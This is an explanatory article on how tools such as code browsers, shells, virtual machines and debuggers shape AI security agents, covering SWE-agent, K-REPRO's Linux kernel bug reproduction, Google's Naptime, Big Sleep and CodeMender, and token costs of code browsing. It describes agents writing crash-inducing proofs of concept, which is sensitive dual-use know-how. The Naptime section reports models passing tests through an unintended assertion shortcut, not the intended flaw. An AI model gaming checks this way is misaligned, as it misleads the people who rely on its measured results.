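# Tool design for AI security agents: code browsing, shells, virtual machines and debuggers

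## How a language-model agent uses tools

A language model takes in text and produces more text. A model trained on code can discuss a bug, but it cannot open a file, run a test or start a computer. To look for security flaws in software or repair them, it needs other programs that carry out such actions when it requests them. An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop, in which it requests actions, receives the results and decides what to do next. Each action it can request is a *tool*, with a name, a description and arguments, and the tools available for a task make up its *toolset*. The program around the model, which supplies the tools, instructions and memory, is the *scaffold*.

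Two agents built on the same model can differ considerably in what they accomplish because one lacks a tool that the other has, or has a clumsier version of it. Agents that work on flaws in code usually have tools to read source files, run commands, control a test machine and pause a running program.

### Flaws, crashes and test machines

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a program that lets someone do something the program's owner did not mean to allow, such as reading another user's files. Many bugs don't allow anything of this kind. The most obvious symptom of a serious bug is a *crash*, in which the program or the whole operating system reaches a state from which it cannot continue, and stops. Engineers who know of a bug usually begin with *reproduction*, which means making it occur again in a test environment. They can then check whether a repair works and which older versions have the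 same problem.

Crashes are an unreliable signal, though, because a program can misuse memory and keep running. Suppose a program stores a list of ten numbers and, through a counting mistake, reads an eleventh. Often the computer returns whatever is stored next to the list, and the program continues with a wrong number. A *sanitizer* is a set of checks compiled into the program that stop it as soon as it misuses memory and report where the error occurred.

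If the flaw is in the operating system, each successful test crashes the machine. Researchers therefore work in a *virtual machine* (VM), a simulated computer that they can start, crash and reset without harming the real one. A *snapshot* is a saved state of the VM, and restoring it undoes whatever the last attempt broke.

A *debugger* is a program that pauses another program and shows its internal state. The user marks a place in the code, called a *breakpoint*, and the debugger pauses the program there. In the example of the ten numbers, a debugger paused at the line that reads the list would show the counter at 10, one past the last valid position, which is 9 when counting from zero. GDB is a common debugger for C, the main language of the Linux kernel, and pdb is a debugger for Python.

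### The loop, step by step

A language model only writes text, even when it "uses" a tool. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, the model outputs a structured request, other code runs the operation, and the result is added to the conversation. The model receives the result and the developer's description of the tool, but not the tool's code.

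OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes in detail how Codex CLI, the company's command-line coding agent, runs such a loop. The scaffold first assembles a text containing general instructions, the user's task and a description of every tool. One tool is called "shell" (a shell is a program that runs typed commands). According to its description, it runs a command and returns the output, and its arguments include the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. The model reads this text and produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the scaffold runs it, appends the output to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message without a tool call.

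Developers have begun to write tool descriptions in a shared format. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) gives the example of the Model Context Protocol, in which a service lists the functions it offers and how a model may call them. A developer can then use the same tools in different agents.

In an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a model makes five tool calls to handle the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model first requests a shell command that runs the project's tests. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output, which shows three failures, to the model's context. Next, the model requests two file reads, one for auth.ts and one for its test file. It then requests an edit to auth.ts, followed by a second run of the tests, which all pass. Finally, the model writes a closing message, and the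 loop ends because this message contains no tool request.

Developers can also end the loop. In Anthropic's version, they can cap the number of rounds or the money spent. A cap of two rounds would have stopped this job after the file reads, before any repair. Developers can also block particular tools, in which case the model receives a refusal instead of a result and typically tries something else or reports that it cannot continue.

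A model's *context* is all the text it can see at one step, including earlier tool results. Models read and write in *tokens*, units of text that are often shorter than a word and that providers use for billing. The model processes its whole context at each step, so a large result from an early call counts again at every later step. Suppose the opening text of the repair job takes 4,000 tokens, the first test output adds 1,000, the two files add 3,000, and the edit with the second test run adds another 1,000. The model runs four times, on 4,000, 5,000, 8,000 and 9,000 tokens, so it processes 26,000 tokens in all, although the context ends at 9,000.

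Bolin acknowledges that the amount of text sent over a conversation grows roughly with the square of its length. Caching reduces the resulting computation, because the provider can reuse its earlier work on the unchanged beginning of the text. The context also has a maximum length, which an agent can reach after hundreds of calls. Codex CLI replaces the conversation with a shorter version before it reaches that limit.

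A *trajectory* is the full record of a run, including the model's text, its tool calls and their results. Most of what researchers know about how agents use particular tools comes from reading trajectories and counting what is in them.

### Interfaces made for models

An agent with a shell can in principle do anything that a programmer can do by typing commands, so it is fair to ask why it should need other tools. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, gave the answer that later designers have built on. They argued that language models are a new kind of software user, with abilities and weaknesses of their own, and that tools made for people may suit them badly. A person skims past irrelevant output. A model has to process every token of it, and irrelevant text can make its work worse. The standard shell also has no simple command for changing a few lines in the middle of a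 file, and it gives no warning when an edit leaves the code broken. Yang and colleagues named the layer between model and computer the *agent-computer interface*, and they drew four principles from watching an agent fail and adjusting its tools:

- Actions should be simple. Many shell commands have dozens of options, while the commands in their agent, SWE-agent, have a few, with short documentation.
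- Actions should be compact, so that one step completes an important operation. SWE-agent's edit command replaces a whole range of lines at once.
- Feedback should be informative but brief. After an edit the agent sees the changed part of the file. A search with more than 50 matches returns a suggestion to narrow the query, without the matches.
- Guardrails should stop mistakes from spreading. A linter, which is a program that checks code for errors such as a missing bracket, inspects each edit. If the edit has broken the code, the scaffold discards it and shows the agent the error.

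The SWE-agent paper tests the design on SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real problems from 12 Python projects, in which a repair counts only if the project's tests pass. On a subset of 300 problems, SWE-agent with the model GPT-4 Turbo solved 18%. The same model with only a shell solved 11%, or 7.3% without a worked demonstration first. Because the model was the same in all three runs, the gap of 7 to 11 points comes from differences in the tools and the demonstration.

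Yang and colleagues tested one variant whose results support the advice not to copy human tools. Its search tool was modelled on the one in ordinary code editors, which shows one match at a time and lets the user step to the next. The agent tended to step through every match until it had used up its budget or its context, and it solved 12% of the problems, compared with 15.7% when it had no special search tool.

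Some of the other differences are small. Removing the linter lowered the score from 18% to 15%, which is nine problems out of 300, and chance could account for a fair part of that. The interface was also tuned for GPT-4 Turbo, a model now far behind the best, so the percentages are out of date. The principles have lasted better. Anthropic later gave developers similar advice, which was to choose which tools *not* to build and to return results that use few tokens. Its *Seeing like an agent* reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has about 20 tools, and that the bar for adding one is high because each gives the model one more option to consider.

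Anthropic trains its models on thousands of successful runs that use certain fixed tool definitions, including a shell and a text editor, and reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing. A simple tool that the model was trained on may therefore work better than a more sophisticated one that is new to it. The 2024 experiment could not separate the effect of a tool's design from the effect of the model's familiarity with it.

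### What security agents carry

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers on security agents from January 2023 to March 2026 and recorded which tools each paper described. The most relevant kinds are these:

| Kind of tool | What it gives the agent | Papers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation retrieval | Manuals, vulnerability reports, technical standards | 38 |
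| Vector-store retrieval | Passages from a stored collection, matched by meaning | 29 |
| Penetration-testing frameworks | Toolkits for authorised trial attacks on a system | 25 |
| Shell | Direct execution of commands | 19 |
| Code search | Functions, files and dependencies in a codebase | 17 |
| Execution sandboxes | A closed environment for risky commands | 17 |
| Containers | Isolated, repeatable software set-ups | 11 |
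| Debuggers | The internal state of a paused program | 4 |
| Fuzzers | Automatic trials of very many inputs | 4 |

More agents in this literature look things up than inspect a running program. But the review covers tasks from alert handling in security offices to malware analysis, and many of them involve no program to pause. Nie and colleagues also counted only what a paper explicitly describes, so the true shares may be higher. Among agents that work on bugs in code, debuggers are probably more common than 4 in 100.

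### K-REPRO

K-REPRO is an agent that has code search, a virtual machine and a debugger. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) built it at the University of California, Riverside, and describe it in *Patch-to-PoC*, which studies how well language models reproduce known flaws in the Linux kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and manages memory, files and network connections for every other program. The flaws already have public repairs, or *patches*, but reproducing them still matters because a patch often takes dozens of days to get from the main Linux source to the versions people run. During that time, attackers can study the patch, and defenders need to know which of their systems have the flaw and which repairs are urgent.

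K-REPRO's only input is the identifier of a patch. A fixed procedure, with no language model in it, fetches the kernel source and prepares a runnable kernel from the version just before the repair. The agent then has to write a small program that makes this old kernel crash, which the field calls a *proof of concept* (PoC), together with a report. It may not search the internet. Its tools fall into four groups:

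- Code-browsing tools list the symbols (the named functions and data) in a source file, find where the kernel defines or uses a symbol, and fetch chosen lines.
- VM management tools start and restart the test machine from a snapshot, and compile a test program and copy it in.
- VM interaction tools send commands to the test machine and return its output, including the kernel's own messages.
- Debugging tools set breakpoints, read the kernel's memory and pass commands to GDB.

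These tools connect to Codex CLI through the Model Context Protocol, so K-REPRO runs on the loop that Bolin describes. Its runs used far more tool calls than the five-call repair, averaging 129.5 per bug with one model and 165.1 with the other. These counts exclude the shell commands that Codex ran outside the virtual machine.

The bugs come from KernelCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers for showing that Linux kernel flaws are exploitable. Pu and colleagues took all 116 cases released before 24 November 2025 and kept the 100 whose fix appears in the main Linux source and whose unpatched kernel would start in their test machine. Someone had already triggered each bug, so a failed run cannot mean that the bug was impossible to trigger. However, 84 of the 100 bugs are in networking code, including the kernel's packet filter.

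Pu and colleagues ran each case once with each of two OpenAI models. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, at the "XHigh" reasoning setting, reproduced 56 of the 100 bugs, and GPT-5.1 Codex, at "Medium", reproduced 47. The setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Because both the model and the setting changed, the nine-bug gap can't be attributed to either one alone.

The stronger configuration did much worse on *race conditions*, bugs that appear only when two activities in the kernel overlap in a particular order. It reproduced 7 of the 24 race conditions and 49 of the other 76 bugs.

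Write-ups of many KernelCTF bugs are public, so the models may have memorised the answers. Pu and colleagues tested this by splitting the bugs by patch date at 30 September 2024, the models' knowledge cutoff. The stronger configuration reproduced 34 of the 58 bugs with earlier patches (59%) and 22 of the 42 with later ones (52%). The difference is well within chance for groups this small, so memory may have helped somewhat, but it cannot explain a success rate above half on bugs whose patches the models had never seen.

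Both models date from late 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since, so 56% and 47% are poor estimates of how well the best current models would do with the same tools. *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (2026) introduces a newer agent system, ReproCue, which reproduces bugs that AI reviewers have reported in kernel code. The paper uses K-REPRO as one of its baselines on a separate set of 100 bugs.

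## The 2024 Naptime experiment with and without tools

Two years before K-REPRO, Glazunov and Brand (2024) gave language models a code browser and a debugger and measured the difference the tools made. Both worked at Project Zero, a Google team that searches widely used software for unknown security flaws. They had been building their agent since mid-2023 and named it Naptime because they hoped to nap while it did their work. In June 2024 they published its scores on a benchmark that Meta had released two months earlier.

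### The benchmark

For *CyberSecEval 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) generated small programs of about 100 lines, each with a deliberate flaw, and asked models for an input that would exploit it. Because the programs were new and random, no model could have memorised the answers. A score of 1.0 meant the model had solved the test, and a lower score meant partial success. The models did badly, though those with broader programming ability scored higher. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that models needed further work before they could exploit flaws proficiently.

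Glazunov and Brand thought the format made the tests unrealistically hard. The model received the whole source file and had to give one answer in a fixed layout that left no room for reasoning. It could not run the program, see what its answer did or try again. Human researchers guess, test and revise, and a benchmark that rules this out could miss an advance in what models can do.

### Five principles and four tools

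Glazunov and Brand proposed five principles for testing models on this kind of work:

1. *Space for reasoning.* The model should explain its thinking at length, which had consistently given them more accurate results.
2. *Interactive environment.* The model should be able to run the program and correct near misses.
3. *Specialised tools.* The model should have what a human researcher has, such as a debugger and a way to run scripts, through interfaces simple enough not to overwhelm it.
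4. *Perfect verification.* The task should have an outcome that a program can check with certainty, such as a crash.
5. *Sampling strategy.* The model should make several independent attempts, each free to follow a different idea. Glazunov and Brand had hoped that a model would weigh several ideas within one attempt, but found this very inefficient.

Naptime had four tools. The code browser returned the source of a named function or variable and listed the places that referred to it. Programs of 100 lines hardly need this, but the researchers had large codebases in mind. The Python tool ran scripts in a closed environment, so that the model could calculate values it might otherwise guess, such as the 32-bit binary form of a whole number. The debugger ran the target program on an input the agent chose, paused it at breakpoints and evaluated expressions there. The reporter let the agent end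 the attempt by giving up or declaring success. If the agent declared success, a separate component checked whether the program had crashed. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps.

### Buffer overflows

A *buffer overflow* occurs when a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, overwriting the memory next to it. In the benchmark's buffer overflow tests, the model had to use such a flaw to make the program print a score it could not reach in normal operation. Glazunov and Brand first reran Meta's original prompt on four models, then gave the same models Naptime's tools.

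| Model | One answer, no tools | Best of 20 answers, no tools | One attempt with tools | Best of 20 attempts with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

GPT-4 Turbo needed only ten attempts to reach 1.00. Glazunov and Brand claimed an improvement of up to 20 times, the ratio of that score to the 0.05 Meta had measured. This compares the best of ten attempts with a single answer. If both results are based on twenty attempts, the ratio is five.

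One attempt with tools, of at most 16 steps, scored 0.71, while twenty separate answers without tools scored 0.20, so extra tries cannot explain the difference. Even the 0.20 overstates how well the models did without tools, because all their successes came from a rule that gave half credit for an input whose length fell within a narrow range. The GPT models did better than the Gemini models without tools because their answers varied more, which made it more likely that one would fall within that range.

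The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the tools themselves. Naptime applied all five principles together, and no model had the chance to reason at length without tools, which might have closed part of the gap. Later researchers removed tools one at a time to separate such effects.

### The sanitizer and the repeated attempts

In the "advanced memory corruption" tests, the model had to make the program crash, so the original set-up could mark a good answer as a failure when the misused memory caused no crash. Glazunov and Brand compiled the test programs with AddressSanitizer and reran the prompt without tools. GPT-4 Turbo's score doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rose from 0.16 to 0.28. The models had received no new help, so the scores rose because the tests detected more of their correct answers.

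This makes the version with the sanitizer the proper baseline for Naptime, which used the same sanitizer. Against that baseline, the tools added almost nothing on a single attempt. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 without tools and 0.36 with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.28 and 0.26. Gaps this small mean little, because the same model with the same prompt scored 0.05 on the buffer overflow tests when Meta ran them and 0.02 when Google did.

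Over twenty attempts, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.42 without tools and 0.76 with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.35 and 0.60. Tools and repeated attempts each helped little alone but a good deal together. For GPT-4 Turbo, tools alone added 0.04 and nineteen more attempts alone added 0.10, but the two together added 0.44.

A likely reason is that a model tends to give similar answers when it answers the same question twenty times without feedback. An agent's attempts differ more because the results it receives depend on what it tries first. The scores are consistent with this explanation, though the experiment did not test it. Without tools, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose only from 0.40 after ten answers to 0.42 after twenty.

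Even with tools and twenty attempts per test, GPT-4 Turbo left about a quarter of the tests unsolved. If every test had been equally hard for it, with a 36% chance of success on each attempt, the chance of failing all twenty would have been 0.64 to the power of 20, or about one in 7,500. Some tests must therefore have been much harder for it than others.

Glazunov and Brand also doubled the number of attempts to 40, which raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 0.60 to 0.68 and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash's from 0.53 to 0.67. When they instead kept 20 attempts and doubled the length of each to 32 steps, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.76. Both changes allow up to 640 steps per test, so if the two runs used the same tests, longer attempts helped the model more than extra ones. Some of the shorter attempts had probably run out of steps before the agent could finish an approach that was working.

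### An unintended easy solution

While reviewing the memory corruption results, Glazunov and Brand noticed that many of the generated programs had a much easier solution than Meta had intended. These programs shared a small helper function with an *assertion*, a check that stops a program when a condition is false. The assertion failed whenever the function received a character of the wrong kind. The benchmark counted the stop as a crash, so a model could pass without finding the memory flaw.

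They removed the assertion and ran the tests again. The table gives the best of 20 tries, with the sanitizer in every case.

| Model | Original tests, no tools | Original tests, tools | Corrected tests, no tools | Corrected tests, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

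With tools, the correction lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by 0.21 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's by only 0.02, which put Gemini ahead. The GPT models had evidently taken the shortcut more often. Tools still improved scores after the correction, but GPT-4 Turbo's gain fell from 0.34 to 0.23. Naptime's headline score of 0.76 therefore overstates what the agent could do with memory flaws, and 0.55 is the better figure.

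The shortcut also shows a weakness in the principle of perfect verification. Every crash the checker reported was real, but it could not determine whether the flaw under test had caused the crash.

### Smaller models

On the buffer overflow tests, the two smaller models gained far less from the tools than the two larger ones. Glazunov and Brand attribute this partly to the prompt. Meta's prompt did not mention that the model had to exploit a memory flaw, and Naptime's prompt also left this out. Judging from the trajectories, the smaller models often seemed unable to work this out. When the researchers added one sentence telling the model to find a vulnerability and use it to get the top score, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 over twenty attempts.

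For that model, adding the sentence improved results more than the toolset had without it. The researchers expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to benefit in the same way. They reported no run with the sentence but without tools, so the baseline may also be lower than it needed to be.

Their other explanation is that to succeed in Naptime, a model must request the source code, write working Python, run the target program and report the result, all within one attempt. Suppose a strong model does each step correctly 95% of the time and a weak one 70%. The strong model would complete all four steps in 81% of attempts and the weak one in 24%. A simpler set of tools would probably help small models, but Glazunov and Brand kept the flexible design because they expected real software to require it. They left out models from the French company Mistral because they could not get the multi-step set-up to run reliably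 through its service.

The corrected memory tests complicate this explanation. GPT-3.5 Turbo again gained little, 0.07 over twenty attempts, but Gemini 1.5 Flash gained 0.27, slightly more than GPT-4 Turbo. A small model could evidently use the tools when the task was clear, so the unclear prompt probably caused much of Flash's trouble with buffer overflows.

### From the benchmark to real software

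Meta released the next version of its benchmark a month after Naptime. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) cited the Naptime gains, but its own tests of finding and exploiting flaws still used toy programs and left out tools and agent designs. The paper listed both choices as limitations. Its conclusion that models did not yet offer dramatic help with such work therefore applies to models without tools.

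Glazunov and Brand were also cautious about their result. Every test in the benchmark contains a bug, which the agent has to reach by feeding input to one small program. But much of real security research is working out where to look in a large system and what an attacker could control there.

Their project took on that problem later in 2024, when researchers from Google DeepMind joined and Naptime became Big Sleep. In its first report on the new agent, Google Project Zero (2024) announced that Big Sleep had found a previously unknown, exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The SQLite developers fixed the flaw the day they learned of it, before it appeared in an official release.

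The team had narrowed the search by collecting recent changes to SQLite's code and discarding trivial ones by hand. It gave the agent the description and altered lines of a change, and the agent had to look for related problems that remained in the current code. Researchers call this search for bugs similar to a known one *variant analysis*. Attackers had repeatedly found similar bugs after a repair, and a known bug gives the agent a definite idea to start from. Willison (2024), in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, thought the task suited language models because they are good at matching patterns.

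In the successful run, on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the agent read the relevant functions in the code browser and then used the debugger to run a test adapted from the one that accompanied the change. The test failed because it depended on an optional module that this copy of SQLite lacked. After the debugger returned the error message, the agent went back to the code browser to look for a built-in feature that could replace the module. Some steps later the program crashed. The agent had been vague about what it expected to go wrong, but after examining the crash it identified the cause and wrote an accurate report. The bug was only loosely related to the change the agent had started from.

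An assertion stopped the program in this case too, because the team had given the agent a build with SQLite's internal checks switched on. An ordinary build leaves these checks out and would have kept running with corrupted memory. Similar checks had made it easy for models to score points in the benchmark, but this one revealed a real flaw in SQLite.

Google Project Zero then ran a fuzzer on SQLite for 150 hours of processor time without finding the bug. That comparison somewhat favours the agent, since the fuzzer handles text formats such as database queries poorly. The team thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably find at least as many bugs. It described one successful run without saying how many had failed, and it did not test the model on SQLite without tools. The result shows that a 2024 model with these tools could find a real bug, but not how much the tools contributed.

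### Big Sleep in 2025 and 2026

Google has since reported much more about Big Sleep's results than about its design. In *A summer of security*, Walker (2025) announced that the agent had used information from Google's threat intelligence staff to find a second serious SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, previously known only to attackers. Google refused to explain how the agent had found it, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*. In August 2025 Google listed 20 more flaws in open-source software. TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues* reported that Big Sleep had found and reproduced each one without help, and that a human expert reviewed them before Google informed the developers.

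*Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes a related Google agent that repairs flaws. CodeMender still relies on a debugger and a source code browser, but it also has fuzzing, several kinds of program analysis, and a second model that compares the old code with the new and checks whether the repair broke anything. In one case, the crash report pointed to an overflow in one area of memory. After studying the debugger's output and searching the code, the agent traced the fault to a different part of the program, which tracked nested elements while reading an XML file. By October 2025, Google had contributed 72 of CodeMender's repairs to open-source projects, and human researchers reviewed each one before submission.

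The principle of repeated attempts has also lasted. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) presented a small, cheap model that CodeMender calls up to five times for a single report. Popa and Flynn gave three models the same number of calls on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The new model found 55 distinct confirmed issues, the general-purpose Gemini 3.5 Flash found 47, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. These figures compare models, so they don't measure the value of any tool.

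By mid-2026 Big Sleep and CodeMender were checking all new changes to Chrome's code every 24 hours. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), these checks kept more than 20 vulnerabilities out of the released browser in May. The Chrome team also built its own group of agents early that year. Unlike Naptime, these agents examine source code without running it, and a separate system later tries to reproduce the bugs that they and outside researchers report. One bug the agents found had been in the browser for more than 13 years. The team still uses fuzzing, which it considers especially good at finding bugs that arise when distant parts of the code interact.

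## Tools for browsing code

Naptime's code browser was hardly needed for test programs of 100 lines. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines, and an agent working on it has to find the few hundred that matter. At ten tokens a line, 30 million lines come to 300 million tokens. *The Navigation Paradox in Large-Context Agentic Coding* (Paipuru, 2026) gives a maximum context of one million tokens for Claude and two million for experiments with Gemini.

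A smaller codebase might fit in the context window, but the agent would have to process it again at every step. If a project of 50,000 lines takes 500,000 tokens, an agent that loads all of it and then works for 40 steps processes at least 20 million tokens, most of them irrelevant to its task. Caching lowers the cost, but *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that cached text was still the largest item in the cost of coding agents, even though a token the model writes costs roughly 80 times as much as a cached one. Agents that read selectively still use most of their tokens on reading. *SWE-Pruner* (2026) found that reading took 76.1% of the tokens used by a shell-only agent on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 repair problems.

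An agent can also miss relevant files in a small codebase, because it has to know that a file matters before it opens it. Paipuru gave Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, a web application of about 3,500 lines in 40 files, which it could easily have read in full. In ten of the tasks, the description shared no words with some of the required files. On average, the agent left about a quarter of the required files in those tasks unopened.

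### What a browsing tool returns

Browsing tools like K-REPRO's return small pieces of code, or only their locations. An agent fixing a bug in a function named parse_date can look up the definition, which returns a file name and a line number. It can also look up references to find the places that mention the function, or list the file's symbols to see their names without the code. If it then requests lines 210 to 250, it adds about 400 tokens to its context, compared with 30,000 for the whole 3,000-line file.

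To answer such requests quickly, the tool needs an index of the code. K-REPRO uses CodeQuery, which combines two older indexing programs, cscope and ctags, and stores its index in a database. It accepts partial names and can restrict a search to certain file paths. Other agents use a *language server*, a program that keeps an index up to date as files change. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a lookup tool of this kind that takes a symbol name and, optionally, a file path to narrow the search.

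Small details of a tool's output affect how much an agent reads. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,200 bug-repair trajectories for code that an agent had fetched twice. In one run, an agent with only a shell printed a whole 2,243-line file without line numbers at its second step. It later reread three pieces of the file, of 74, 79 and 47 lines, to locate the exact places it needed. Claude Code's reading tool numbers the lines, and Claude Code made fewer repeat reads of this kind.

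Claude Code sends *subagents*, helpers that run on a cheaper model, to explore the code, and they return summaries without the code. When the main agent needs the exact lines, it has to fetch them again, and this accounted for half of Claude Code's repeat reads. Across the four set-ups that Hu and colleagues studied, between 11% and 18% of the lines the agents fetched were lines they had already seen.

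### Text search, symbol lookup and call graphs

Most coding agents browse code with plain text search, usually using a program called grep. Some can also look up symbols or consult a *call graph*, a map of which functions call which others.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | A word or pattern | Every line that contains it | Common names match too many lines, and related code may use other words |
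| Symbol lookup | A name, sometimes with a file | Where the code defines or uses that name | Several functions can share a name, and an excerpt may omit the line that matters |
| Call graph | A function | The functions that call it and those it calls | The graph can miss real callers or include false ones |

Suppose the project with the date bug has three functions named parse_date. A text search returns every mention of all three, including those in comments and tests. Symbol lookup narrows this to the three definitions, but if the tool returns just one without listing the others, the agent may repair the wrong function. A tool that returns only the first 30 lines of a 90-line function can also hide the fault, especially if the output isn't marked as truncated.

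Call graphs have trouble with *indirect calls*, in which a program stores a function in a variable and later calls whatever the variable holds. For example, if a project keeps a table of date formats, each with its own parsing function, no line of code may call parse_date by name. Leaving indirect calls out of the graph hides real callers, while including too many possible targets adds callers that don't exist. *Neuro-Symbolic Indirect-Call Analysis under Opaque Pointers* (2026) reports roughly 58,000 indirect calls in version 5.1 of the Linux kernel. It introduces a more precise way to resolve such calls, and the improved graph helped find 17 bugs in widely used C software, including three that had been in the kernel's ext4 file system for at least 14 years.

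Agents often do well without specialized tools for browsing code. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?*, compared two agents with the same model on 274 problems from SWE-bench Lite. Codex, which relied on text search, included every function changed by the real repair in its top five guesses for 83.2% of the problems. LocAgent, which moves through a graph of the code, did so for 59.5%. The two scaffolds differ in more than their search tools, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the graph. *LARGER* (2026) suggests that text search is hard to beat because code is full of distinctive names, which are easy to search for.

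Codex often failed in ways that a call graph should prevent. It would find the right file but stop at the line that called a function instead of going on to the function itself, or it would confuse functions with similar names. However, when Lin and colleagues offered an agent an optional call-graph tool on 20 problems, it mostly kept using grep. They then added a comment above each function listing what used it, so that an ordinary search would turn up this information. The share of problems located rose by 2.2 percentage points, the agent needed 1.6 fewer rounds, and repeated runs varied about half as much, but input tokens rose by about 10%. In large projects, listing only a function's callers worked better, because listing what each function calls scatters the names of popular functions across the code and clutters searches for them.

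Paipuru also gave Claude Code a graph tool, which returned the files directly connected to a given file. On the ten tasks with hidden links, the agent opened 99.4% of the required files, compared with 76.2% without the tool. On tasks whose wording pointed to the right files, a simple ranking by matching words found every required file, compared with 90% for the unaided agent and 89% for the agent with the graph tool. The agent did not use the graph tool in 58% of the runs that offered it, despite an instruction to use it before making any edit. These results come from one small application and measure which files the agent opened, not whether its changes worked.

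*Codebase-Memory* (Vogel, Meyer-Eschenbach and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of agents' answers to questions about 31 codebases. An agent with a code graph scored 83%, and one that searched and read files scored 92% but used ten times as many tokens. The graph agent did at least as well in 19 of 31 programming languages on questions about code structure, such as which functions have the most callers. An agent can therefore use a graph to answer questions about connections in the code with fewer tokens, but it still needs to read a function to repair it.

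### Browsing in K-REPRO

K-REPRO made an average of 40.5 browsing calls per bug in its stronger configuration (31% of all its tool calls) and 38.7 in the other (23%). When Pu and colleagues removed certain command-line programs from the test machine, browsing rose by 5.2 calls per bug in the stronger configuration and 14.3 in the other. Those programs had handled the details of communicating with parts of the kernel, so the agents now had to learn these details from the source code.

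Reading the right code seems to matter more than the number of calls. Pu and colleagues studied 13 bugs that had public write-ups but that the agents never reproduced under any conditions. The agents had misunderstood the cause of eight of them. For example, one patch and its description both mentioned a type of kernel object, so the agents concentrated on that type, but the memory error was in a related type that neither mentioned.

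Agents succeeded on another bug in only one of the conditions that Pu and colleagues tried. The bug depended on the kernel's cryptography code, which has several interchangeable implementations of the same operation. Most of the agents read files that declare the operations but don't contain the code that performs them. The successful agent searched the folder that holds the implementations and learned that the bug could appear only with certain ones. It is hard to get from an operation to its implementation by following names, because the kernel chooses the implementation while it runs.

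The agent that succeeded had a shortened prompt, without the usual advice to analyse the code before testing. With that prompt, the same model made about six fewer browsing calls per bug on average, so extra browsing probably doesn't explain its success. It may also have been lucky, since the same agent can solve a bug in one run and fail in the next.

### Where the tokens go

Pu and colleagues counted calls, but a call can return ten tokens or ten thousand. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (October 2026), Lu and Chen sorted the tokens of 200 trajectories by what the agent was trying to do. The trajectories come from CyberGym, a benchmark of real flaws in open-source C and C++ projects. The agent received the source code and a small program that passes input to it, and had two hours to find a flaw and make the program crash.

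Four agents (Codex, OpenCode, Cybench and EnIGMA) each worked on the same ten tasks, once unaided and once with each of four methods meant to make agents more efficient. Together they used 777 million tokens, of which 43.1% went to locating and understanding code and 17.3% to reasoning about the flaw and how to trigger it. The rest went to other work, such as planning, setting up the environment, and writing and running test inputs.

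To get these figures, the researchers labelled 32,924 *turns*, each of which is one request to the model, by purpose, not by the command the agent used. A text search counts as locating code if the agent is looking for a file, and as reasoning about the flaw if it is checking a suspicion. Two of the researchers labelled every turn in 20 trajectories by hand and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They used these labels to write rules, which a script applied to all 200 trajectories.

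They then had Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, check the script's labels. Codex found that the script often filed a turn under general code understanding when the agent was reading code to test a particular idea about the flaw. The researchers redrew the boundary between the two categories and reran the rules on the affected turns, which moved 3,065 turns, about 9% of the total, from understanding code to reasoning about the flaw. The share of tokens for understanding code fell from 55.8% to 43.1%, and the share for reasoning about the flaw rose from 4.8% to 17.3%.

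The combined share hardly changed, at 60.6% before and 60.4% after. It is more reliable than the split, which depends on where one draws the line between two activities that both consist largely of reading code. The final line closely matches human judgement. Two researchers labelled 300 more turns without seeing the script's labels, and the script agreed with their joint verdict on 94% of an ordinary sample and 96% of a sample of borderline cases.

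The shares also count all the earlier context that the model reprocesses at each turn. A file search late in a long run therefore counts for far more tokens than the same search at the start, so 43.1% doesn't measure how much code the agents read. Understanding code took 60.3% of EnIGMA's tokens but 39.7% of OpenCode's.

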